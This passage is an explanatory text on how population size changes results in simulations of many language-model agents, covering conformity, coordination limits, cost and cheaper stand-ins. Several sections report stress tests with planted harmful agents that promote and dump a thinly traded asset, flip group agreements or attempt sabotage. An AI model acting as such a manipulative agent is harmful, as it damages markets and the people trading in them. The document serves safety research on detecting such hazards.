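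The network also determines how many hostile agents are needed to overturn an agreement. Passaro and colleagues took populations of 10,000 agents that had settled on one of two words and replaced some agents with ones that always said the other. On the network with the most unequal connections, the median share needed to flip the population was 3 per cent if the hostile agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they held the least-connected positions. For most models, populations on networks were easier to flip than those in which any two agents could meet, so a simulation without a network can make a population look more robust than it is.

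A larger network may also give each agent more contacts, which changes how the agent behaves. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents running on a small Mistral model how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether they would share it too. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, an agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same proportion, an agent shared it 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

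The agents responded to both the number and the proportion of their contacts who had shared a post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six of them had shared. For an agent with 152 contacts, the threshold was between 12 and 18. Someone who measures agents in a small group and assumes they respond only to the proportion will therefore mispredict how far a post spreads in a large network. Baumann and Starnini predicted the spread among 1,000 agents well after measuring the response separately for each number of contacts.

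### Agreement among up to 1,000 agents

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) examines how large a group of agents can get before it stops reaching unanimous agreement. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, labelled with letters. The program repeatedly picks an agent, shows it a list of the other agents' current opinions and asks which opinion it wants to support. Agents have no memory and are not rewarded for agreeing.

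For nine of the ten models tested, one formula fits the agents' choices well. Let m be the lead of the first opinion as a share of the group, from −1 when nobody holds it to 1 when everybody does. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The *majority force*, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0, they choose at random. In a large group, agents stay divided if β is below 1. If it is above 1, most of them come to agree, but not necessarily all. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet tend to point the same way.

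Unanimity gets harder as the group grows, even if β stays the same. When everyone else agrees, an agent with β = 2 still picks the other opinion 1.8 per cent of the time. A group of ten will usually have no dissenters at a given moment, while a group of 1,000 will have about 20. Unanimity becomes impractical roughly when the expected number of dissenters reaches one, which happens when β falls to ½ ln N. The researchers call the population size at this point the *critical group size*.

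The majority force of most models also weakened as the list of opinions got longer, which lowers the limit further. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. Models with higher scores on the knowledge test MMLU generally had higher limits. The direct evidence at 1,000 agents is thin, because the researchers timed how long GPT-4 Turbo took to agree in only one run at that size.

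Failing to reach unanimity may make little difference to safety. The 1,000 agents with β = 2 count as uncoordinated, yet about 980 hold the same opinion. If that opinion were "sell", the other 20 would have little effect on the market.

The limit may also reflect how the prompt presents the opinions. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with six models and found that GPT-4o's majority force stopped declining once the prompt included a count of each opinion. Itkin concludes that the limit comes from the model's difficulty reading a long list, not from the social dynamics. But when asked only which opinion was more common, GPT-4o did equally well at every list length, and De Marzo and colleagues had found little change in simple counting tasks. The model can apparently read a long list, but it seems to use the list less reliably when asked for an opinion instead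 of a count.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, followed even narrow majorities at every size Itkin tested, so the limits found in 2024 may not apply to current models. Itkin's estimates for older models are also much higher than those limits, at about 900 for GPT-4o, partly because Itkin uses a looser definition that counts the group as coordinated until β falls to 1.

Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that these agents had no correct answer to find and no work to divide, so the experiment shows that large groups can agree but not that they can carry out a complex plan.

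When the opinions mean something, agents also have preferences of their own. In their later study of conformity, De Marzo and colleagues added a bias, h, to the formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

If β is large enough and h small enough, a group can stay on the opinion that its members would not choose from an even start. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of about 100 opinion pairs met this condition. In one case, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. On a question about renewable energy, where the model's bias was stronger, even 225 fixed-opinion agents had only a temporary effect.

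In the theory, the number of stubborn agents needed is a fixed share of the group, so a group ten times larger would need ten times as many. But the experiments used groups of 50, and if β weakens in larger groups, the share will change. In the magnet model, the time until a group escapes a bad agreement by chance grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a simulation of 20 agents might recover by itself from an agreement that 2,000 agents would keep indefinitely.

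### Harmful agents in a growing society

*WolfSociety* measures how many harmful agents it takes to make a simulated financial society collapse. Agents exchange messages on a social network and trade in a shared market for 30 days. In the main scenario, harmful agents buy a thinly traded asset, promote it and sell once others have bought. A run counts as a collapse if, on any day, the harmful messages have spread widely and either the price is badly distorted or the market is short of buyers and sellers.

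The researchers tested six population sizes, with 12 runs for each proportion of harmful agents. The *collapse boundary* is the proportion at which half the runs collapse.

| Agents | Collapse boundary | Harmful agents at the boundary | Highest proportion tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 | 10% |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7.2 | 6% |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11.0 | 5% |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17.2 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30.0 | 3% |
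| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44.0 | 2.2% |

The proportion of harmful agents needed for collapse fell by about half, while the number needed rose ninefold. *WolfSociety* summarises this as a power law, in which the required proportion scales as N^(−0.222), where N is the population size. The exponent would be 0 if collapse always took the same proportion of harmful agents, and −1 if it always took the same number. At −0.222, doubling the population lowers the required proportion by 14 per cent and raises the required number by 71 per cent.

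Starting from 4.7 per cent at N = 100, the formula gives

4.7% × (2,000/100)^(−0.222) = 2.4%

at N = 2,000, or 48 harmful agents, close to the measured 44. This is not an independent test, because the researchers used the 2,000-agent result to fit the exponent. Without it, the exponent is −0.176, and the fitted line predicts 2.6 per cent, or about 53 agents.

The results for the two largest populations are also the least certain. Both boundaries lie at the highest proportion tested, which implies that six of the 12 runs collapsed there. With one fewer collapse, there would have been no boundary within the tested range. The researchers tested lower proportions in larger populations, so they could not have found a boundary above 3 per cent at N = 1,000 or 2.2 per cent at N = 2,000. In a separate check with six runs per setting, the 2,000-agent boundary lay beyond the tested range under all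 three ways of controlling the agents. The true decline may therefore be less steep than the exponent suggests.

Extending the formula to a million agents gives a boundary of about 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 harmful agents, but no evidence supports that number. A million is 500 times the largest population tested, and small errors in the exponent cause larger errors in the boundary the further the formula is extended. The 95 per cent interval for the exponent runs from −0.152 to −0.283, which would put the boundary anywhere from 1.2 to 0.35 per cent. Even that range assumes that the same power law continues. The boundary could level off, for example if 30 days is too short for messages to cross such a large network.

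A fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in larger societies. In settings where most runs did not collapse, severity was proportional to N^(−0.894), so a tenfold increase in the population, N, cut severity to about an eighth. To test whether this was because bigger markets absorb the same trades more easily, the researchers reran the experiment with the market's capacity fixed, growing with the square root of N, and growing in proportion to N. Severity fell at a similar rate each time.

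Network reach affected the collapse boundary much more clearly than conformity did. Doubling the average number of connections lowered the boundary by 1.7 percentage points, or roughly half, averaged over populations of 300 and 1,000. Making agents follow social information more strongly barely changed it. When harmful messages could not travel beyond their first recipients, the collapse rate never reached 50 per cent in the range tested.

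The definition of collapse helps explain this, because the spread of messages alone gives the same six boundaries as the full definition. In practice, the experiment measures when a message reaches enough of the network. The experiment is also weak evidence about language models in particular, because only about 5 to 10 agents per run used one and the rest followed written rules. A version with no language model still showed a decline, from 4.75 per cent at 100 agents to 3.0 per cent at 1,000.

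No run collapsed in the scenario where harmful agents traded with one another to make an asset look popular and then withdrew. The researchers tested populations of 300 and 1,000, with harmful agents making up as much as 12 per cent. Twelve runs without a collapse in one setting are still consistent with a collapse rate of up to 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The severity score is more informative because it never exceeded 0.083, on a scale where 1 counts as collapse. More runs at those settings would probably not have changed the result, but a longer simulation or a larger share of harmful agents might have.

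### Predicting where a mechanism stops working

Running a simulation at many sizes is expensive, so it helps to know in advance where the results are likely to change. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, propose estimating this by checking three things separately: the mechanism, which determines how often a piece of information reaches a decision; the agents, which determine what happens when it does; and the observation plan, which determines whether the measurement means the same thing at every size.

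The effect of a mechanism at population size N is then

E(N) = Σⱼ qⱼ(N)Δⱼ(N) + interactions

Here j is a route by which information can reach an agent, qⱼ is the share of decisions that information reaches by route j, and Δⱼ is how much that information changes a decision it reaches. A researcher can often work out qⱼ from the program's code and measure Δⱼ by questioning one agent at a time.

In a simulation with rule-based agents, for example, a victim of bad behaviour told four others. As the population grew by a factor of 100, the share of decisions that relevant gossip reached fell from 75 to 1.3 per cent, and its effect almost vanished. When the researchers replaced gossip with a public record, the record reached about 93 per cent of decisions at every population size and the effect held steady at −0.48. The agents responded in the same way in both versions, so gossip lost its effect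 entirely because q fell.

Wu and Xiao also found that the population size at which gossip fails is proportional to the number of agents each message reaches multiplied by how long the message remains available. This rule held when agents could remember any number of reports. It failed in an earlier version with limited memory, probably because new reports pushed out old ones, although the researchers also changed their definition of failure between versions.

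Other mechanisms depend on agents meeting again. When agents cooperated only with partners who had treated them well before, cooperation collapsed as the population grew from 20 to 40, because randomly paired agents no longer met often enough. On a grid where agents kept the same neighbours, a minority continued to cooperate at every size from 10 to 100,000. A hazard that spreads through repeated contact, such as a cartel enforced by retaliation, might likewise vanish from a large simulation with random pairing but remain possible among regular trading partners.

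The wording of a prompt can create a finite-size effect in language model simulations. Wu and Xiao asked agents whether to give money to a partner whom others had reported for selfishness. When the prompt stated the number of reports, the researchers detected no effect of the population size it mentioned. When it also gave the reports as a percentage of the population, the stated population size affected decisions in both models tested. Five reports are 12.5 per cent of a population of 40 but 0.5 per cent of 1,000, so showing percentages makes the same five reports look weaker in a larger population.

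In a small test with language-model agents, the researchers planted one agent that always behaved selfishly. With eight agents, reports about it led to ten refusals to give, some of which set off further refusals. With 64 agents, no agent received such a report in any of 945 decisions, so the larger simulation provides no evidence of how agents respond to them.

Measurements can also produce false size effects. A slow process may seem to fail in large populations when it only needs more time, and a mechanism may seem useless at every size if behaviour is already at its maximum without it. Commercial models can change between runs. In one test, the share of agents that gave money without any information about their partner rose from about 60 to 93 per cent within days under the same model name. If a researcher had run the small populations first and the large ones days later, that change would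 have looked like an effect of size.

The method predicts the shape of a change better than the population size at which it happens. For one published model, it put the transition at a population two to two and a half times too small. It also wrongly predicted that population size would not affect one language model's responses to prompts with percentages. Wu and Xiao give no overall forecast when a mechanism has routes that interact strongly or responses that nobody has measured.

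### Choosing the sizes

Testing one population size cannot reveal a finite-size effect, and testing two cannot show whether results change gradually or suddenly between them. A better design uses several sizes that differ by a roughly constant factor, such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. Equal steps such as 800, 900 and 1,000 require far more computation and would have missed nearly all of the change with population size in the naming game. Small populations need more repeat runs because chance affects their results more, but each run takes little computation.

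If theory or a pilot suggests a threshold, the population sizes tested should include some well below it and some well above it. For example, if a forecast puts the threshold at 100 agents but could be wrong by a factor of 2.5, the threshold could be anywhere from 40 to 250. Runs with 30 and 300 agents would fall on either side of that range, and runs in between could locate the threshold. One of the sizes should match the population that the conclusion is about. If that isn't feasible, the conclusion should extend only to the largest size tested.

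Some population sizes give unusual results for reasons unrelated to scale. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed agents on grids whose edges wrap around and got different results for odd and even side lengths. On such a grid, neighbours can alternate perfectly between two opinions only if the side length is even. The study used even side lengths for its main comparison, and cost limited it to roughly a threefold range of them. Testing a neighbouring size, such as 101 as well as 100, is a cheap way to catch such effects.

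The designer also has to decide whether to hold the contacts per agent, the turns per agent and the way prompts describe the group fixed as N grows, as well as the number or proportion of harmful agents. If the total number of turns is fixed, each agent in a larger population gets fewer turns. Large populations may also need more rounds. In the naming game, agreement on the sparsest network took up to 12 times as long as when any agent could meet any other. Running the population sizes in mixed order keeps changes in a commercial model from biasing the comparison.

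To find a tipping point, a study needs to vary the share of harmful agents at every population size, from levels where collapse is rare to levels where it is nearly certain. For *WolfSociety*, that would mean testing 2,000 agents at 3, 4 and 5 per cent, which would show whether the boundary is as low as 2.2 per cent.

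## The cost of scale and cheaper substitutes for agents

A study that tests five population sizes, with several base models and many seeds at each, needs far more computing than a single run. Most of the bill is for calls to the language model, and a designer can estimate it as

cost = N × T × a × c × k × π × R

Here N is the number of agents, T the number of rounds, a the share of agents that take a turn in each round, c the number of model calls per turn, k the number of tokens per call, π the price per token and R the number of runs.

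*WolfSociety* spent $1.62 in 2026 on the 15,902 calls to the model DeepSeek V3.2 in its main experiment, or about a hundredth of a cent per call. If that count includes answers reused from a cache, the price per call was about twice as high. The calls were short, with replies of at most 160 tokens. Assuming each call used 300 tokens in total, the price was about 34 cents per million tokens.

The table applies that price to the forty-agent social network described at the start, and to the same network with a million agents. Both run for 100 steps, with 30 per cent of agents active at each step. The number of calls per turn and the length of each call are assumptions.

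| | 40 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1,200 | 30 million |
| Calls, at three per turn | 3,600 | 90 million |
| Tokens, at 3,000 per call | 10.8 million | 270 billion |
| Cost of one run | $3.70 | $92,000 |

A model that costs ten times as much per token multiplies both totals by ten.

The number of model calls can depend more on how each agent works than on how many agents there are. Van Duijn and colleagues give students a simulated café with three agents, and warn that even this is computationally demanding. Each step covers ten seconds of simulated time, and each agent makes four model calls per step, to perceive, retrieve memories, plan and act. An eight-hour day has 2,880 steps, so three agents need about 35,000 calls, nearly ten times as many as the forty-agent network.

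Some of the numbers in the formula also depend on one another. If every agent reads a line from every other agent, the text per call grows with N, so the total cost of reading grows with N². With ten times as many agents, reading costs about a hundred times as much. Each turn can get more expensive as a run goes on, because agents accumulate memories that the program adds to their prompts.

### Dividing a fixed budget

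A fixed budget must be split among agents, rounds, runs, base models and prompt variants. The budget for the million-agent run, which had 30 million turns, would also cover 25,000 runs of the forty-agent network if all the models cost the same.

| | One large run | Many small runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per run | 1,000,000 | 40 |
| Base models | 1 | 5 |
| Prompt variants per model | 1 | 10 |
| Runs of each combination | 1 | 500 |
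| Upper bound on the hazard's rate per run if it never appears | 95% | 0.6% for each combination |

The last row uses the formula for clean runs at 95 per cent confidence and counts each run as one trial, however many agents it contains.

The large run can reveal hazards that need many agents in one place. A service might fail only when 100,000 requests arrive in the same step, or a rumour might die out in a small group but keep reaching new readers in a large one. Both designs contain a million agents in total, so a type of agent that occurs once in 100,000 should appear about ten times in either. Such an agent could influence a whole society in the large run, but could reach only 39 others in a small run.

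The small runs can reveal hazards that depend on the model or the wording of the prompt, and outcomes that occur by chance in only some runs. Some could also mix models to test for failures in interactions between different models.

A sensible compromise is to spend half the budget on small runs and half on larger ones. At the same price per turn, that pays for 12,500 runs with 40 agents and 500 runs with 1,000 agents. The larger runs should cover the combinations of model and prompt that looked dangerous in the small runs, plus some randomly chosen ones that looked safe, because a hazard that needs several hundred agents will not show up with only 40. This plan would still miss any hazard that needs 100,000 agents.

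To go further on the same budget, designers use *stand-ins*, which are cheaper substitutes for full language-model agents, or call each agent less often.

### Activating only some agents

The simplest way to cut cost is to leave most agents idle in each round, as the forty-agent network does. Cost then falls in proportion to the share of agents that are active. OASIS, the million-agent simulator, does this too, and van Duijn and colleagues point out that it saves more because some of its agents' actions involve no model call.

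The mix of agents is nominally unchanged, but each agent acts less often. With a 1 per cent chance of acting in each of 60 steps, as in the largest OASIS run, about 12 per cent of agents would act twice or more, and about 340 in the million would act five times or more. A hazard that requires an agent to build trust and then abuse it therefore has few chances to occur. Hazards that need many agents to act at once are also limited. If panic selling needs 5 per cent of agents to sell in the same step, it cannot happen when only about 1 per cent are active.

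### Stored choices

For their naming game, in which pairs of agents try to pick the same word, Flint and colleagues replaced the language model with a table of its choices. The method has four steps:

1. List every memory an agent could have.
2. Put each memory into a prompt and read the model's score for each permitted word.
3. Convert the scores to probabilities and store them.
4. During the simulation, look up an agent's current memory and draw a word with the stored probabilities.

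If wᵢ is the score for word i and τ is the temperature, the stored probability is

P(i) = exp(wᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ/τ)

An encounter has four possible results, because the agent and its partner each choose one of two words. An agent remembers up to five encounters, so the number of possible memories is

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

A run with 10,000 agents can last 1,000 rounds of 10,000 encounters each. Two agents choose in every encounter, so calling the model for each choice would take up to 20 million calls. The table replaces these calls with 1,365 entries and is reused for every run and population size.

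The saving depends on the game having few possible histories. If agents remembered ten encounters, the table would need 1.4 million entries. If they remembered five encounters but had ten words to choose from, it would need about ten billion. Agents that write free text have no finite list of possible memories. When Flint and colleagues let agents add short reasons to their choices, the higher cost limited how large a population they could test.

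Every agent draws from the same table, so agents differ only in their memories and in chance. Giving them personas would require a table for each persona. Mixing four models would require only 5,460 entries in total, and a researcher could then simulate any mixture in any proportion. Flint and colleagues suggest such mixtures for future work.

The table also cannot produce any response that its designer did not list. A real agent might refuse to play or propose a third word, but the stored version can only choose one of the two listed words. The method therefore works well for measuring how often a known outcome occurs at different population sizes, but it cannot reveal new kinds of behaviour.

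Flint and colleagues checked the table in two ways. For one model and one word pair, they prompted the model 1,000 times with each of the 64 possible memories of exactly three encounters. The answers differed from the stored probabilities at the 5 per cent significance level in four cases, about as many as chance would produce. They also simulated whole populations using both the table and live calls, for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results closely matched.

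The second check is less precise because it used 50 live runs per data point for two of the combinations and 20 for the third. If the true chance of an outcome is one half, 50 runs estimate it to within about 14 percentage points and 20 runs to within about 22. The check on single prompts covered three remembered encounters, while the main experiments used five. These results support the table for this game, but the checks could miss modest errors.

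### Rules with a few language models

Most traders in *WolfSociety* follow written rules for one of five roles, such as risk-averse or trend-following. Language models control at most 5 per cent of agents in a population of 100 and 0.5 per cent in a population of 2,000.

Even those agents trade only indirectly. Every five simulated days, the program sends the model a short description of the market and the agent's position. For an ordinary investor, the model returns settings such as appetite for risk, scepticism towards other people's messages and whether to post. For a harmful agent in the main scenario, it sets how hard to promote the asset, whether to sell that day and how positive to sound. Ordinary code turns these settings into messages and trades, so the model can make a known fraud more or less aggressive but cannot introduce a new one.

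The researchers reran the experiment with no language models and with twice the usual number. For each version, the table shows the collapse boundary (the proportion of harmful agents at which half the runs collapse) and the exponent for its decline as the society grows.

| Version | Boundary, 100 agents | Boundary, 1,000 agents | Exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 4.75% | 3.0% | 0.164 (−0.009 to 0.251) |
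| Usual number of language models | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0.181 (−0.063 to 0.289) |
| Twice as many | 4.75% | 2.8% | 0.190 (−0.081 to 0.276) |

The three versions look similar, but each had only six runs per setting and every interval includes zero, so no version on its own establishes that the boundary falls with size. The intervals are also wide enough that using language models could change the exponent considerably.

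If the versions really are the same, the pattern comes from the rules and the network, not the language models, because it remains when every language model is removed. *WolfSociety* also includes a much simpler comparison, with no market and no language model, in which agents join in once enough of their contacts have. The boundary also fell with population size in this comparison, from 1.5 per cent at 100 agents to 0.2 per cent at 2,000.

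The same reasoning applies to a test with five other base models. The boundary fell from between 5.25 and 5.5 per cent at 100 agents to between 2.6 and 2.8 per cent at 1,000, and three of the models gave the same figures as each other at both sizes. This is limited evidence that the result holds for any model, because changing the base model changed the controller of at most 5 per cent of agents in the smaller society and 0.9 per cent in the larger, and those controllers only adjusted a few settings. Models that would behave very differently if they ran the whole society could easily give similar results in this test. Each run also used a single base model, so the test does not cover populations that mix them.

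A better test would increase the share of language-model agents from 5 per cent to 25, 50 and 100 per cent to see whether the boundary moves. Cost was probably not the obstacle. At the price the researchers paid per call, repeating all 96 main runs at 100 agents with a model controlling every agent would cost about $6, and repeating all 84 runs at 2,000 agents would cost about $100. These estimates assume that the model controls agents through the same settings, with six calls per agent over the 30 days. Letting the models decide on every trade would cost more but would be most likely to reveal something the rules leave out.

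### Representatives with sampled correction

Population surveys question a sample and infer the rest, and a simulation can do the same with its agents. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, developed such a method, whose name stands for Adaptive Prototype Simulation. In their main test, agents with profiles derived from the World Values Survey respond to news of an imaginary chemical attack on a subway, choosing among five options in each of eight rounds. The method works as follows:

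1. The program groups agents with similar profiles and sets aside those with the most unusual ones.
2. In each round, it calls the language model for selected representatives of each group, known as *prototypes*, and for all the unusual agents.
3. Every other agent takes the answer favoured by the prototypes most similar to it, with closer ones usually counting for more.
4. The program then calls the model for a random sample of the agents it had skipped. It uses their real answers to correct the population total and to decide which groups need more prototypes in the next round.

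To illustrate the correction in the last step, suppose 1,000 agents copied their answers, and 200 of those answers were to stay at home. The program checks 100 of these agents at random. Of the 100, 20 had copied the answer to stay at home, but 28 choose it when asked. Each checked agent represents ten, so the program adds 8 × 10 = 80 to the total and reports 280 instead of 200.

A full simulation of ten million agents needs 80 million calls. The method used 209,900, or one for every 381 calls in the full simulation. Running time fell by a much smaller factor, from 9.6 days to 27 hours, because grouping the agents and processing the results took most of the remaining time.

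Zheng and colleagues compared the results with full simulations in which every agent called the model. They measured the gap between the distributions of answers with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they become more different. They also counted how many individual agents had the same answer in both.

| Agents | Calls saved | Divergence in the last round | Agents with the same answer |
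|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.8-fold | 0.014 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 4.7-fold | 0.021 | 64% |
| 1 million | 96-fold | 0.062 | 52% |
| 10 million | 381-fold | 0.094 | 54% |

The error grows down the table along with population size, but the two largest populations also had a much smaller share of agents calling the model, and they ran on a different model, GLM-4-Flash, because its provider offered free access. We therefore can't tell from the table how much each of these changes contributed to the error.

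The population totals are much more accurate than the individual answers. At ten million agents, nearly half had a different answer than they would have had in the full simulation. The sampled correction fixes only the reported total, so the program still puts the uncorrected copied answers into other agents' prompts in the next round.

Copying can make a minority disappear from those prompts. Suppose each prototype has an independent 10 per cent chance of choosing to panic, and an agent copies the majority of its five nearest prototypes. The agent panics only if at least three of the five do, which happens 0.9 per cent of the time. A correction can restore the reported total to 10 per cent, but other agents still see fewer than 1 per cent of the copying agents panic, so the simulation will understate panic if it spreads by example.

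The method may miss very rare behaviour. If ten agents in ten million would attempt sabotage in a given round, a full simulation includes all ten. The method makes about 26,000 calls per round, so if it chooses agents without regard to this behaviour, it has about a 2.6 per cent chance of calling any of them. Calling every agent with an unusual profile helps only if saboteurs have unusual profiles, and Zheng and colleagues do not claim that this catches every minority opinion.

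A simpler method may be enough for a researcher who only wants the totals. With 15,500 calls at 10,000 agents, the divergence was 0.011 for APS and 0.016 for one version of ordinary stratified sampling, in which the researcher samples from each group separately. That gap is small, given that a similar APS run with the same divergence had a 95 per cent interval from 0.007 to 0.019. A method that trained a low-compute predictor during the simulation had a divergence of 0.017.

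### Smaller and cheaper models

Switching to a cheaper model keeps the rest of the simulation intact, including free text and tools, but it changes every agent's base model and therefore the population that the results describe. Flint and colleagues made a milder change of this kind when they compressed their three open models to 4-bit precision so that each fitted on a single graphics processor. Their comparison of stored and live answers did not test what the compression changed.

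Using a cheaper model can hide hazards or create false ones. In the games described earlier that reward copies for choosing differently, several small models did far worse than a pair choosing at random would, while a much stronger model did nearly as well as possible. A designer who tested the small models to save money would have predicted coordination failures that the stronger model mostly avoids. A cheap model could also miss a hazard that requires planning it can't manage.

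A cheap model is more useful for exploring than for reaching conclusions. It can help a designer fix the environment, find out which settings matter and list suspicious events. The designer then needs to run the expensive model only on those settings and on some where the cheap model found nothing.

### Uniformity built in by the stand-in

Researchers testing whether agents on one model fail together have to be especially careful with stand-ins, because the choice of stand-in can determine the result. Suppose 100 agents each fail independently on 10 per cent of cases. To save money, the designer calls the model for only ten of them and has each of the other 90 copy one of the ten, which creates ten groups of ten whose members always fail together. The effective number of agents falls from 100 to ten, and the chance that all ten members of a given group fail on the same case rises from one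 in ten billion to 10 per cent. The designer would observe common-cause failures that the copying had created.

Reusing stored replies can have the same effect on a smaller scale. *WolfSociety* caches every reply and returns it whenever the program sends an identical request. This makes the experiment reproducible, but it also means that two agents in identical circumstances receive the same reply, when separate calls might have produced different ones.

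Replacing language models with rules can cause the opposite error, making a market look safer than it is. The rule-based traders in *WolfSociety* receive private signals with their own random noise, and they don't read text, so they cannot all misread it in the same way. In the trading experiment with false commentary, whole populations of language-model traders followed misleading text. Replacing most of those traders with rules would have removed this weakness from the simulation.

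A stand-in therefore has to match the agents it replaces on whatever the study measures. To study joint failures, a researcher should run a small population of full agents and check that the stand-ins' errors are similarly correlated, because matching the average failure rate is not enough. For a study of mixed populations, the check should use mixed populations too. Zheng and colleagues tested their method with six other language models and found low divergence with each, but these tests again compared only the distribution of answers and individual matches.

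The comparison should also cover the whole run. In a test with 10,000 agents over eight rounds, Zheng and colleagues found a divergence of 0.015 at the end, but it had reached 0.094 earlier in the run. Checking only the final round would have missed this larger error, and the simulation could have misrepresented a hazard in the middle of the run without the error showing in the final totals.

Large runs are too expensive to repeat with full agents, but a researcher can check parts of them. The program saves the situations that stand-ins faced, including some from late in the run, and sends a random sample to the real model. The model should be able to answer in its own words and use its tools, so that it can take actions the stand-in could not. Checking 1,000 situations at 3,000 tokens each costs about a dollar at the price above. If no reply contains such an action, and the situations are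 independent, these actions occur at most 0.3 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. A run with 30 million turns could still include up to 90,000 of them.
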